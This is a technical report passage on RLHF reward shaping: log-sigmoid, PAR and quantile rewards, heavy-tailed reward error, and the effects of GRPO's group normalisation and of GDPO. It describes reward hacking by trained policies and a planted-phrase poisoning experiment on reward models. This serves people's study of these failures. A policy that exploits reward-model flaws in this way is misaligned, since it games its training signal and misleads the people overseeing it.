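Unlike a length correction, which also uses the response's length, three other transformations use only reward-model scores. They keep the ranking of responses to each prompt, so best-of-n with a single reward returns the same response with or without them. But they shrink the gaps between high scores, so a policy in training gains less from raising a score that is already high.

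### Three curves with a flat top

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt, apply the sigmoid function and take the logarithm:

reward = log sigmoid(r − r_ref)

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm. Their references are responses from the starting policy, and they average over M of them:

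reward = average over m of sigmoid(r − r_ref,m)

They call this Preference as Reward (PAR), because each term is the Bradley-Terry probability that the response would beat that reference.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) replaces a response's score with its quantile, which is the chance that the response outscores a random one from the starting policy to the same prompt. A tie counts as half a win.

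The table compares the three rewards, assuming that the starting policy's scores for the prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 and that every reference response has the median score.

| Score minus reference | Log-sigmoid | PAR | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4.018 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| −2 | −2.127 | 0.119 | 0.159 |
| 0 | −0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | −0.127 | 0.881 | 0.841 |
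| 4 | −0.018 | 0.982 | 0.977 |
| 6 | −0.002 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Moving a response from 4 to 6 points above the reference adds about 0.02 to each of the three rewards. Moving it from 4 to 2 points below the reference adds 1.89 to the log-sigmoid reward, almost as much as to the raw score, but only 0.10 to PAR and 0.14 to the quantile reward. The log-sigmoid reward therefore gives the strongest incentive to improve the worst responses, while the other two increase most for improvements in the middle of the range.

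Raising the KL coefficient also restrains a policy, but it shrinks every reward gap in the same proportion. Compression favours steady policies over erratic ones with the same average raw score. Under PAR, a policy that always scores 2 points above the reference earns 0.88, while one that scores 0 and 4 points above it equally often averages 0.74.

### Where the log-sigmoid comes from

Wang and colleagues derive their formula from a definition of success. Suppose that each response has some probability of being good. A reasonable aim is a policy that samples the starting policy's responses in proportion to that probability, or more generally

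new probability ∝ starting probability × P(good)^(1/β)

KL-penalised training produces a policy proportional to starting probability × exp(reward / β). If the reward is log P(good) and β = 1, this is the starting policy conditioned on the response being good. If "good" means that a rater would prefer the response to the reference, the Bradley-Terry model gives P(good) = sigmoid(r − r_ref), so the reward is log sigmoid(r − r_ref).

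Suppose one response would beat the reference 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, while the log-sigmoid reward multiplies it by 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart.

The reference score sets where the curve flattens. For harmlessness, the reference came from variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, where a refusal would be a poor standard, it was the estimated 85th percentile of the scores of responses sampled from the starting policy, with 64 responses per prompt.

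They tested the method on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from Bai and colleagues, using half of the data to train the reward models and half to train the policy, a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They trained with PPO at many KL coefficients and measured win rates with two evaluators, a larger reward model and an LLM judge. Under both evaluators, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw one at every distance from the starting policy. Because the comparison holds that distance fixed, the gain can't be due simply to the policy moving less.

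At about the same distance, policies trained on the transformed reward also had fewer very low and very high scores. They relied less on two habits that the raw scores had encouraged, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. The reward model still gave those habits higher scores, but the policy gained little from them once a response had passed the reference. Below the reference, they would still earn almost full credit. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller one, so it would miss any bad habit that the raters liked.

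Neither part of the formula worked alone. Subtracting the reference score made no difference, as one would expect, because it shifts every answer to a prompt by the same amount. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference was worse than using raw scores. A reward model's arbitrary offset for each prompt is harmless in raw scores, but it determines where the answers fall on the log-sigmoid curve. If the model adds 50 points to every answer to a cookery prompt, all the answers lie on the flat part and the policy learns almost nothing from them. If it instead subtracts 50 points, they all lie on the straight part, where the differences between scores are not compressed.

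### When one reward can pay for another

Developers who want a policy to be both helpful and harmless often add two reward-model scores. With raw scores, a gain of 10 points in helpfulness can offset a loss of 10 points in harmlessness. Compressing the scores before adding them limits how much a high score can offset a low one.

Suppose one response would beat the reference 90 per cent of the time on each of two properties, and another would beat it 99 per cent of the time on one but only 45 per cent on the other. Each response's raw scores relative to the reference add up to 4.39, so training on them favours neither. With the log-sigmoid reward and β = 1, training multiplies the balanced response's probability relative to the other's by 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8. Best-of-n could also choose differently here, because a sum of transformed scores can rank responses differently from a sum of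 raw ones.

A log-sigmoid reward can rise by at most log 2, or about 0.69, above its value at the reference level, which limits how far a gain in one property can offset a loss in another. If a response starts at the reference level on both helpfulness and harmlessness, even an enormous gain in helpfulness can offset a fall of only about 1.1 raw points in harmlessness.

If the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and response, the sum of the log-sigmoid rewards is the log of the probability that the response is good by both criteria. The judgements may not be independent, because a rater who finds an answer dangerous may also be inclined to call it unhelpful.

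Wang and colleagues compared their transformed sum with the best-performing of nine weighted sums of raw scores. They counted a response as a win if the larger reward model scored it above the starting policy's median on both properties. The transformed sum did better with best-of-n, for n up to 191, and with PPO. It did better even close to the starting policy, where overoptimisation is slight, which suggests that limiting how far one property can be traded for the other was useful in itself. Its advantage was larger further from the starting policy, where the raw sum led to reward hacking.

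The developer still decides how much each property matters, but does so by choosing references instead of explicit weights. Setting a lower reference for helpfulness makes that reward flatten sooner, which shifts the training towards harmlessness. Compressing the rewards does not protect a property that no reward model measures.

### Training on a bounded preference score

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other ways of restraining PPO. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open language model, on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a set of general requests. The reward model agreed with about 70 per cent of held-out preferences. After one pass through the data, they used an LLM judge to measure each policy's length-corrected win rate against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2.0.

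| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score minus running mean, divided by running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% |
| Log-sigmoid, with the 85th percentile as reference | 47.6% |
| Score from a reward model with averaged weights from five others | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
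| PAR | 70.8% |

The starting policy would score 50 per cent. Training on raw scores ruined the policy. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace and defence, one such policy began, "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads". Ordinary normalisation did no better. Clipping also failed, perhaps because its limits follow the running mean and so rise with the policy's scores. Another reward model had a separate output for length-related features, which the researchers discarded before training the policy. That policy also scored 0 per cent, and it wrote the longest answers of all.

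The researchers used ten reference responses per prompt by default, but PAR performed similarly with one. When they extended training to a second pass, the win rates of the two runners-up declined while PAR's stayed high.

The log-sigmoid result looks much worse than the one from Wang and colleagues, but the two comparisons differ. Every method in the table used the same KL coefficient, 0.005, so the figures reflect both the shape of each curve and how far the policy moved from its starting point. In another experiment, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate of a policy trained on raw scores. A stronger penalty or earlier stopping may therefore produce part of PAR's lead.

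Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR hardly improves the win rate of the best checkpoint (saved version of the policy). It mainly keeps the policy good for longer during training, so developers can be less precise about when to stop. In their runs, the reward curve levelled off during that period, which developers could use as a signal to stop.

### Where the preference score stops tracking the judge

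PAR's reward is meant to be a probability, so its calibration can be checked against a judge's choices. Fu and colleagues did this for policies trained with several of the methods. The average preference score tracked the judge's win rate up to a score of about 0.8. Above that, the relationship weakened, and a higher score no longer reliably meant a better policy. Bai and colleagues had similarly found that reward models became less reliable as training pushed their scores up.

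PAR reduces the incentive to enter the region above 0.8, but only gradually, and it doesn't correct the scores there. The slope of the sigmoid is p × (1 − p), where p is the preference score, so the curve is still 64 per cent as steep at 0.8 as at its midpoint, and 19 per cent as steep at 0.95.

A weak KL penalty also magnifies small differences in a bounded reward. With β = 0.005, the probability ratio between a response that scores 0.95 and one that scores 0.90 would be about 22,000 times as large under the ideal policy as under the starting policy. Training normally stops long before the policy reaches that ideal, which is one reason the speed of learning matters so much in these experiments.

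### Other models and training methods

In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues compared PAR with raw scores on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data, using four language models. With PPO, training on raw scores eventually damaged three of the models. Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero after about 2,600 steps with raw scores but remained stable with PAR. Llama3.1-8B also collapsed with raw scores, while its win rate stayed above 60 per cent with PAR.

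The fourth model, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved gradually with either reward. With GRPO, it reached a win rate of about 84 per cent with raw scores and 81 per cent with PAR. The researchers suggest that earlier training in reasoning had made this model less sensitive to the shape of the reward, but they did not test this.

PAR also failed to stop overoptimisation in GRPO training of Llama3.1-8B. When the model was trained on raw scores, its win rate fell from about 68 to 52 per cent while the score kept rising. The win rate also fell under PAR as the score rose, and ended near 62 per cent. DPO reached about 74 per cent.

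Very large rewards make PPO's value function harder to train. PAR helps less with GRPO, which has no separate value function. This supports the researchers' view that much of PAR's advantage comes from stabilising the value function. To that extent, PAR fixes a problem with the scale of the scores. GRPO also divides each group's rewards by their spread, which may undo some of the compression when all the responses in a group score highly.

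The theorem that accompanies this argument is weak. It limits the variance of the total reward to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on later rewards. The researchers' first experiments used γ = 0.999, which makes the limit one million. The value function's error was smaller and steadier in the PAR runs, which is better evidence for the argument.

To check the LLM judge, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of responses from the Gemma2-2B run with PAR. One preferred the trained policy in 70 per cent of cases and the other in 71.5 per cent, close to the judge's 68.5 per cent, though each agreed with the judge on only about three-quarters of individual pairs.

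### Quantiles, and when to stretch the top instead

A quantile doesn't depend on the reward model's units, and its average over a policy's responses is the policy's win rate against the starting policy, as scored by the reward model. A developer who wants to maximise that win rate under a KL penalty can therefore train directly on the quantile.

Balashankar and colleagues estimate a response's quantile by sampling 100 responses per prompt from the starting policy and counting how many score lower. For any one prompt, the estimate has at least a 95 per cent probability of being within 0.14 of the true quantile at every score. A response that outscores all 100 receives exactly 1, so raising its score further doesn't increase the reward.

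They call this procedure calibration, and they describe reward models as typically miscalibrated because scores plotted against ranks do not lie on a straight line. But the procedure uses no labels, so it is a normalisation in this report's terms. A response at the 0.9 quantile outscores 90 per cent of the starting policy's attempts, but it may still be wrong if all of those attempts are wrong. Quantiles also give every prompt the same spread of rewards, so trivial choices count as much as serious ones.

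A quantile also makes it easy to adapt the reward to how people will use the policy. If users will see the best of four samples, the policy should produce an excellent response some of the time, and its worst responses matter little. Balashankar and colleagues therefore train on the reward e^(10u), where u is the quantile, which stretches the top of the scale. Raising u from 0.9 to 1 adds about 14,000 to the reward, while raising it from 0 to 0.1 adds less than 2.

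If an attacker will draw several samples and keep the most harmful, the bottom of the scale matters most. The transformed reward used in this case is −e^(−10u). Raising u from 0 to 0.1 increases it by 0.63, while raising u from 0.9 to 1 increases it by less than 0.0001.

They tested both curves with PaLM 2 models, using as the judge a larger reward model that matched human preferences on 76 to 78 per cent of pairs. Compared with the best competing method at a similar distance from the starting policy, the stretched reward raised the best-of-four win rate by up to 3 per cent on helpfulness and 8 per cent on summarisation. The other curve raised the worst-of-four win rate on harmlessness by up to 5 per cent. So flattening high scores is sometimes the wrong choice even when the reward model is accurate, because the best curve depends on how people will sample from the policy.

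### A phrase planted in the training data

One experiment in *InfAlign* seems to show that calibration can change which response a reward model scores higher. The researchers added a phrase to the start of every preferred response in the training data, "Sorry, I can't help you with that" for harmlessness and "Sure" for helpfulness. In the test data they added it to the rejected responses instead, so a reward model that had learned to score the phrase highly would choose wrongly. The calibrated reward models were more accurate on this test than the uncalibrated ones.

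The quantile formula can't explain this result, because Balashankar and colleagues prove that it never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt. If a reward model scores a rejected response that begins with "Sure" above the preferred one, the rejected response's quantile can't be lower than the preferred one's. With only 100 samples the two quantiles can tie, but a tie doesn't show which response is better.

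They describe training uncalibrated and calibrated reward models, so the calibrated model was probably a separate network, trained separately. Such a network can learn a different ranking, especially if the planted phrase is less closely tied to the label in its training responses. In that case, the improvement came from retraining.

The experiment also tests a different fault from a misaligned criterion. The reward model had learned to reward answers that began with "Sure", an accidental feature of its data, although raters had not chosen answers for that reason. The original human choices could be used to detect this error. If raters had preferred such answers, the labels in an ordinary test set would have reflected that preference, and a reward model that ignored the word would have been less accurate.

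### Rare, enormous errors and the KL penalty

Flattening high scores also protects against a failure that a KL penalty can't prevent. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a score as the sum of a response's true value and an error, and study the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as t grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed, unlike normal distributions.

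They prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an average score as high as one likes while its KL divergence from the starting policy is as small as one likes. The proof constructs such a policy by making very high scores slightly more common. Suppose the starting policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, for t above 1. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds about 15 points to the average score and gives a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats.

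With light tails this doesn't work. If the probability of a score above t is e^(−t), the same two changes each add about 10 points and about 10 nats of KL divergence. More generally, a policy very close to the starting one can't greatly raise the average of a light-tailed quantity. So if true value is light-tailed and only the error is heavy-tailed, the policies in the heavy-tailed example would gain almost no true value. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. Their theorem shows that such policies exist and satisfy the training goal extremely well, but not that training will find one.

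They found no sign of heavy tails in the open reward models they tested. For example, the scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. They also searched for unusual strings with high scores. A policy that wrote the best of these strings 1 per cent of the time would be about 13 nats from the starting policy and gain only about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out rarer strings with higher scores.

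### What a bounded score changes

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, as under PAR or the quantile method, responses that a policy gives one time in 100,000 can add at most 0.00001 to its average reward, so the construction above fails. Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to the square root of half the KL divergence, so a policy 0.0003 nats away can gain at most about 0.012. The log-sigmoid reward has no lower limit, but its upper limit of 0 still blocks the construction.

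The limit has to apply to each response's score before averaging. Kwa and colleagues consider a training objective that instead applies a sigmoid to the policy's average score and then subtracts the KL penalty. With heavy-tailed error this makes matters worse, because a tiny shift towards responses with enormous scores earns nearly all the available reward, and the best policy then stays close to the starting one.

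Bounding the rewards doesn't help when a developer selects responses by rank, because any strictly increasing transformation preserves the ranking. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of responses above a threshold eventually falls back to the starting policy's average as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level of true value, but its tail is heaviest for the worst responses. Selecting a smaller and smaller top fraction then drives the average true value down without limit.

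Light tails also don't guarantee a good result if the errors depend on true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, only mediocre responses have large errors, so almost every response with a very high score is mediocre, however strict the selection. They suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation even though open reward models seem to have light tails. If so, bounding the score protects against heavy-tailed errors, which current reward models may not have, but not against the dependence that caused overoptimisation in the gold-reward experiments.

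The three-answer example, where the fabricated answer scores highest and the accurate one lowest, shows how much protection compression gives when the ranking is wrong. Taking the accurate answer as the reference gives these results:

| Reward | Expected true value, β = 1 | Expected true value, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.19 | −1.00 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.53 | −0.52 |
| PAR | 0.58 | −0.28 |

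The starting policy's expected true value is 0.65, so each reward still does damage, and weakening the KL penalty makes it worse.

Compression can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent for which a few huge gains and losses account for much of the true result. If the agent is trained on profits squeezed into a fixed range, it has little more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one. PAR would flatten both large gains and large losses. The log-sigmoid reward would flatten the gains but keep the losses almost at full size, which suits a developer who cares more about avoiding disasters than achieving exceptional successes.

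## Dividing by the group's spread: GRPO and training on several rewards

The compressed rewards compare each response with a reference that stays fixed during training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares each response with the others in its group, so the reference changes as the policy changes.

### How GRPO turns rewards into a training signal

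For each prompt, GRPO works as follows:

1. Sample a group of responses from the current policy, often eight or sixteen.
2. Give each response a reward, which may come from a reward model or from an automatic checker that marks answers right or wrong.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. Make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

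advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Subtracting the mean causes little dispute, because it leaves the average direction of training unchanged.

The division has larger effects. Suppose a group has two responses, with rewards of 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and 1. If the rewards are 0 and 2, the mean and standard deviation are both 1, and the advantages are again −1 and 1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards.

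In larger groups, the division keeps the relative gaps between rewards but removes their absolute size. Four responses that score 2.00, 2.00, 2.01 and 2.01 receive the same advantages as four that score −3, −3, 3 and 3. The division therefore gives extra weight to prompts on which the responses hardly differ, such as the earlier request for a birthday greeting.

### Which prompts gain weight

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect a "question-level difficulty bias". If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0, the standard deviation of the group's rewards is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the proportion of correct answers. It is largest when half the answers are correct, and it shrinks as a question becomes very easy or very hard.

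Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate that without the division, the update is the contrast between the correct and incorrect responses multiplied by the squared standard deviation. Dividing changes the multiplier to the standard deviation itself.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Multiplier without division | Multiplier with division |
|---|---|---|
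| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

An evenly split group still produces the largest update, but that update is now 1.5 times the size of the update from a group with one correct answer, down from 2.3 times. A group whose answers are all correct or all wrong produces no update under either rule.

With large groups, this reweighting makes training maximise the average of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts instead of the average of p. The slope of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50 per cent and about 4.6 at 5 or 95 per cent. Raising the success rate on a hard problem from 5 to 10 per cent therefore counts nearly twice as much as raising it from 50 to 55 per cent on an easier one.

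The two objectives can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy solves each of two problems 70 per cent of the time, while another solves the first 99 per cent of the time and the second 39 per cent. The first policy has the higher average success rate (70 per cent against 69), but the second has the higher arcsine average (2.15 against 1.98).

The effect of this division depends on the training problems. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with success rates from 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10 or above 90 per cent receive 13.9 per cent of the update without the division and 24.7 per cent with it. In their simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3 to 17.0 per cent, because many groups on such problems are all correct or all wrong and contribute nothing.

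The extra weight can be useful. In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of problems reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. But each simulated problem had its own single parameter, so the simulation left out how learning one problem can help or hinder another in a language model.

Liu, Chen and colleagues recommend dropping the division by the standard deviation. In their experiments, wrong answers became shorter and accuracy stayed similar, but they also removed a second division, by the length of each response, which had reduced the penalty per token for long wrong answers. Removing that second division probably contributed more to the shorter answers, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

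### Forecasts that became overconfident

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, did isolate it. They trained policies to forecast the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and rewarded each forecast with the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the forecast equals the true probability, so a policy that maximises it should be well calibrated.

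Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes this property. Every forecast in a group concerns the same question and the same recorded outcome. Suppose the outcome is yes 70 per cent of the time and the policy's forecasts cluster around 0.7. A forecast that is higher by a small amount d gains about d/0.7 when the outcome is yes and loses about d/0.3 when it is no. The average change is

0.7 × d/0.7 − 0.3 × d/0.3 = 0

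so nothing pushes the forecasts away from 0.7. However, the rewards are also more spread out when the outcome is no. If the forecasts have standard deviation s, the rewards have a standard deviation of about s/0.7 after a yes and s/0.3 after a no. After the division, the gain and the loss are both d/s, and the average change is

0.7 × d/s − 0.3 × d/s = 0.4 × d/s

The higher forecast now looks better. The same happens when the forecasts cluster around 0.8 or 0.9, because the division always cancels the larger penalty for a confident mistake. The forecasts keep rising until they reach the highest value allowed.

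Bereket and Leskovec first showed this pattern in a simulation of 10,000 questions in 20 categories, where each category had its own true probability. With the division, the policy gave the highest available forecast for every category with a true probability above 0.5, and the lowest for every category below it. They then used results from laboratory experiments to train Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to forecast whether disabling a gene would strongly affect cells, and saw the pattern again.

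| | Calibration error, simulated data | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy here means the proportion of forecasts that gave the actual outcome a probability above 50 per cent. It hardly changed, so an evaluator who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The original reward and the recorded outcomes were sound. The normalisation caused the problem, and removing it was enough to restore calibration.

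*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* gives another case in which the division changes where training ends. It studies rewards that depend on the other responses in the group, such as a bonus for diversity. Under one such bonus, training settles on a mixture of two answers, and the division shifts that mixture by up to 0.19. When the researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model with groups of four and eight, it ended within 0.01 of the predicted mixture. On a set of opinion-survey questions, however, the division made little difference.

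### Noise in a learned reward

Dividing by the spread can make errors in a reward model's scores more influential. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, treat each score as true quality plus noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 on every prompt, while the responses' true quality has a standard deviation of 2 on one prompt and 0.1 on another. Noise then accounts for 2 per cent of the variance in the first prompt's scores and 90 per cent in the second's.

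The second prompt's scores are close together, so it would have little influence without the division. Dividing gives both prompts the same spread, so the policy learns as much from scores that are mostly noise as from scores that are mostly signal. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result about individual updates. All else equal, halving the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards quadruples the lower bound on the squared error of its normalised update.

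Li and colleagues tested the division while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 requests from real chats, with a reward model trained on human preferences. Removing the division raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7 to 52.6 per cent and the win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 61.1 to 68.1 per cent. On a diversity test, the average number of distinct answers per prompt rose slightly, from 2.08 to 2.28.

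They repeated the comparison with a reward that multiplied quality by a measure of how much a response differed from the rest of its group. With this reward, removing the division raised the number of distinct answers from 3.35 to 5.49 and the AlpacaEval win rate from 51.6 to 55.2 per cent, but the creative-writing result fell slightly, from 69.7 to 68.8.

These results fit the noise explanation, but the researchers did not measure how noisy the scores were on individual prompts. They also found that the division had little effect on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, as their explanation predicts.

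### The case for dividing

The reweighting may also speed up training. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that dividing by the standard deviation works as an adaptive step size. A step that is too large can overshoot where the objective curves sharply. For a simple class of policies, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate is at most proportional to the variance of its rewards. Training can therefore safely take larger steps on prompts with little variance, and the division makes those steps larger.

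Under further assumptions, they show that the division multiplies the bound on how slowly training converges by 2.5 times the average standard deviation within prompts. The bound therefore improves if that average is below 0.4. For right-or-wrong rewards, the average can be at most 0.5. The proof assumes that updates are exact and that learning one prompt does not interfere with learning another. They found that the second assumption was nearly true at the start of training but became less so over time.

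They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on school mathematics problems. For about the first 100 iterations, dividing by the group's spread made no difference. By iteration 300, training accuracy was about 3 percentage points higher with the division on the easier problems and 7 points higher on the harder ones, though these leads later narrowed. Dividing by the group's spread also did better than the older practice of dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch, which doesn't change the relative weight of prompts.

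With a 7-billion-parameter model, dividing by the group's spread made no detectable difference on a training set that the model could already largely solve. It seemed to help on a harder set, but the researchers ran that comparison only once.

This argument is compatible with the evidence on overconfidence because the two concern different kinds of task. If every problem has a correct answer and the policy can learn to solve them all, both objectives have the same best policy, and the division affects only how quickly training reaches it. In the forecasting task, no forecast can be right every time, so the policy has to balance gains under one outcome against losses under the other, and the division changes that balance. The same applies when a policy cannot do well on every prompt, or when a better score on one reward means a worse score on another.

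### Adding rewards before or after normalising

Developers often train on several rewards, such as one for a correct answer, one for the required format and one for staying within a length limit. The usual method adds them up and applies GRPO to the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *GDPO* that this hides differences that matter. If a group has two responses and one earns neither of two right-or-wrong rewards, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both.

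Their alternative, called GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding:

advantage = w₁ × (reward₁ − mean₁) / sd₁ + w₂ × (reward₂ − mean₂) / sd₂ + …

Here sd is the standard deviation of that reward within the group, and the developer chooses the weights w. The advantages are then normalised across the whole batch, which keeps the updates from growing as developers add more rewards. Suppose a group has two responses and two equally weighted rewards. Before the batch normalisation, a response has an advantage of 1 if it earns one more reward than the other response, and 2 if it earns both rewards and the other earns neither.

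Liu, Dong and colleagues also count the different sets of advantages each method can produce. GDPO produces more, which they regard as a more precise training signal. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, argues more broadly that adding the rewards before normalising makes all responses with the same total indistinguishable, while normalising each reward separately generally does not.

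Both points are mathematically correct, but finer distinctions between responses are useful only if they reflect what the developer wants. If the developer wants the highest total reward, responses with equal totals are equally good, and training should treat them alike.

One example in *GDPO* also doesn't work as described. Suppose the first two of three responses earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no update. Liu, Dong and colleagues claim that GDPO does, but with equal weights the normalised rewards are (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) and (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41), which cancel exactly, so GDPO gives no update either.

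### Results with GDPO

The first experiments trained small Qwen2.5 models to call external tools, such as a search function. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy and used the correct format 80.7 per cent of the time with GDPO, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. The gains were smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model, with accuracy rising from 39.2 to 40.9 per cent and use of the correct format from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent.

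GRPO without the division reached 29.3 per cent accuracy but got the format right 0 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute this to unstable training. The rewards' different ranges may also have contributed, since a format error lowers the total by at most 1 point, while correctness can change it by 6. Ordinary GRPO compensates for this when all the responses in a group are equally correct, because the division then scales up the remaining differences in format to the same spread as the rewards in any other group. Without the division, those differences stay small.

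In the second set of experiments, models solved mathematics problems and earned one reward for a correct answer and another for using no more than 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B reached 29.4 per cent accuracy with GDPO and 23.1 per cent with GRPO. It had scored 29.8 per cent before training, so GDPO shortened the answers with almost no loss of accuracy. The share of responses over the limit fell from 91.5 per cent to 6.5 per cent with GDPO and 10.8 per cent with GRPO. On some other benchmarks and models, GRPO was slightly more accurate.

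With three rewards for writing code, the two methods produced programs that passed similar proportions of the tests, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its responses exceeded the length limit less often.

### When format counts as much as correctness

GDPO treats all rewards as equally spread, which is a drawback when some matter more than others. Suppose four responses in the tool-calling task cover every combination of right or wrong answer and right or wrong format. The table weights the rewards equally and omits the final normalisation across the batch, which does not affect the comparison.

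| Response | Correctness | Format | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.15 | 2 |
| Correct, wrong format | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Incorrect, right format | −3 | 1 | −2 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Incorrect, wrong format | −3 | 0 | −3 | −1.15 | −2 |

GRPO favours both correct responses, including the one in the wrong format. GDPO gives that response the same advantage as a wrong answer in the right format, because it divides each reward by its own standard deviation. The standard deviation is 3 for correctness and 0.5 for format, so after the division one point of format counts as much as six points of correctness.

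The exchange rate also changes from group to group. Suppose that three of the four responses now have the right format, and the one without it is correct. Under GDPO, that response gets an advantage of −0.73, while the two incorrect responses each get −0.42. Training would discourage it more than the incorrect ones, because format errors are rare in that group.

Whether this is a mistake depends on how the response will be used. A heavy penalty makes sense if a program reads the response and rejects anything in the wrong format, since even a correct answer is then worthless, but a missing tag hardly matters if a person reads it. The original ranges, −3 to 3 and 0 to 1, don't settle how heavy the penalty should be, because someone chose them too.

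### Stating a priority

Under GDPO, multiplying the correctness reward by ten before normalising has no effect, because its standard deviation also grows tenfold and cancels the change. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026), which builds on GDPO, notes that the same is true for any reward and any positive multiplier. A developer who wants correctness to count for more has to set the weights w, which apply after the normalisation.

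Even those weights may not produce the intended priority if one reward is much easier to earn. In the mathematics experiments, the policy learned to stay within the length limit in about 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell at first. Liu, Dong and colleagues lowered the weight on length to 0.75 and then 0.5, with little effect on how often DeepSeek-R1-7B exceeded the limit. The rate clearly rose only when they lowered the weight to 0.25.

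Changing the reward itself worked better. The length reward went only to responses that were also correct, so the policy no longer received any reward for a short wrong answer.

| DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
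| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO with this rule was the only combination in the table to end above the starting accuracy. The researchers had to supply the judgement behind the rule, that brevity is worth having only in a correct answer, because it cannot be inferred from the spread of the two rewards.

*CorrGRPO* (2026) keeps the ordinary total of the rewards and changes only what GRPO divides it by. In its example with several rewards, one reward accounts for 91 per cent of the total's variance, so it almost alone determines how much the division shrinks the update. The new divisor removes this effect of scale. But the divisor is the same for every response in a group, so the rewards' original ranges still determine how much each reward counts relative to the others.

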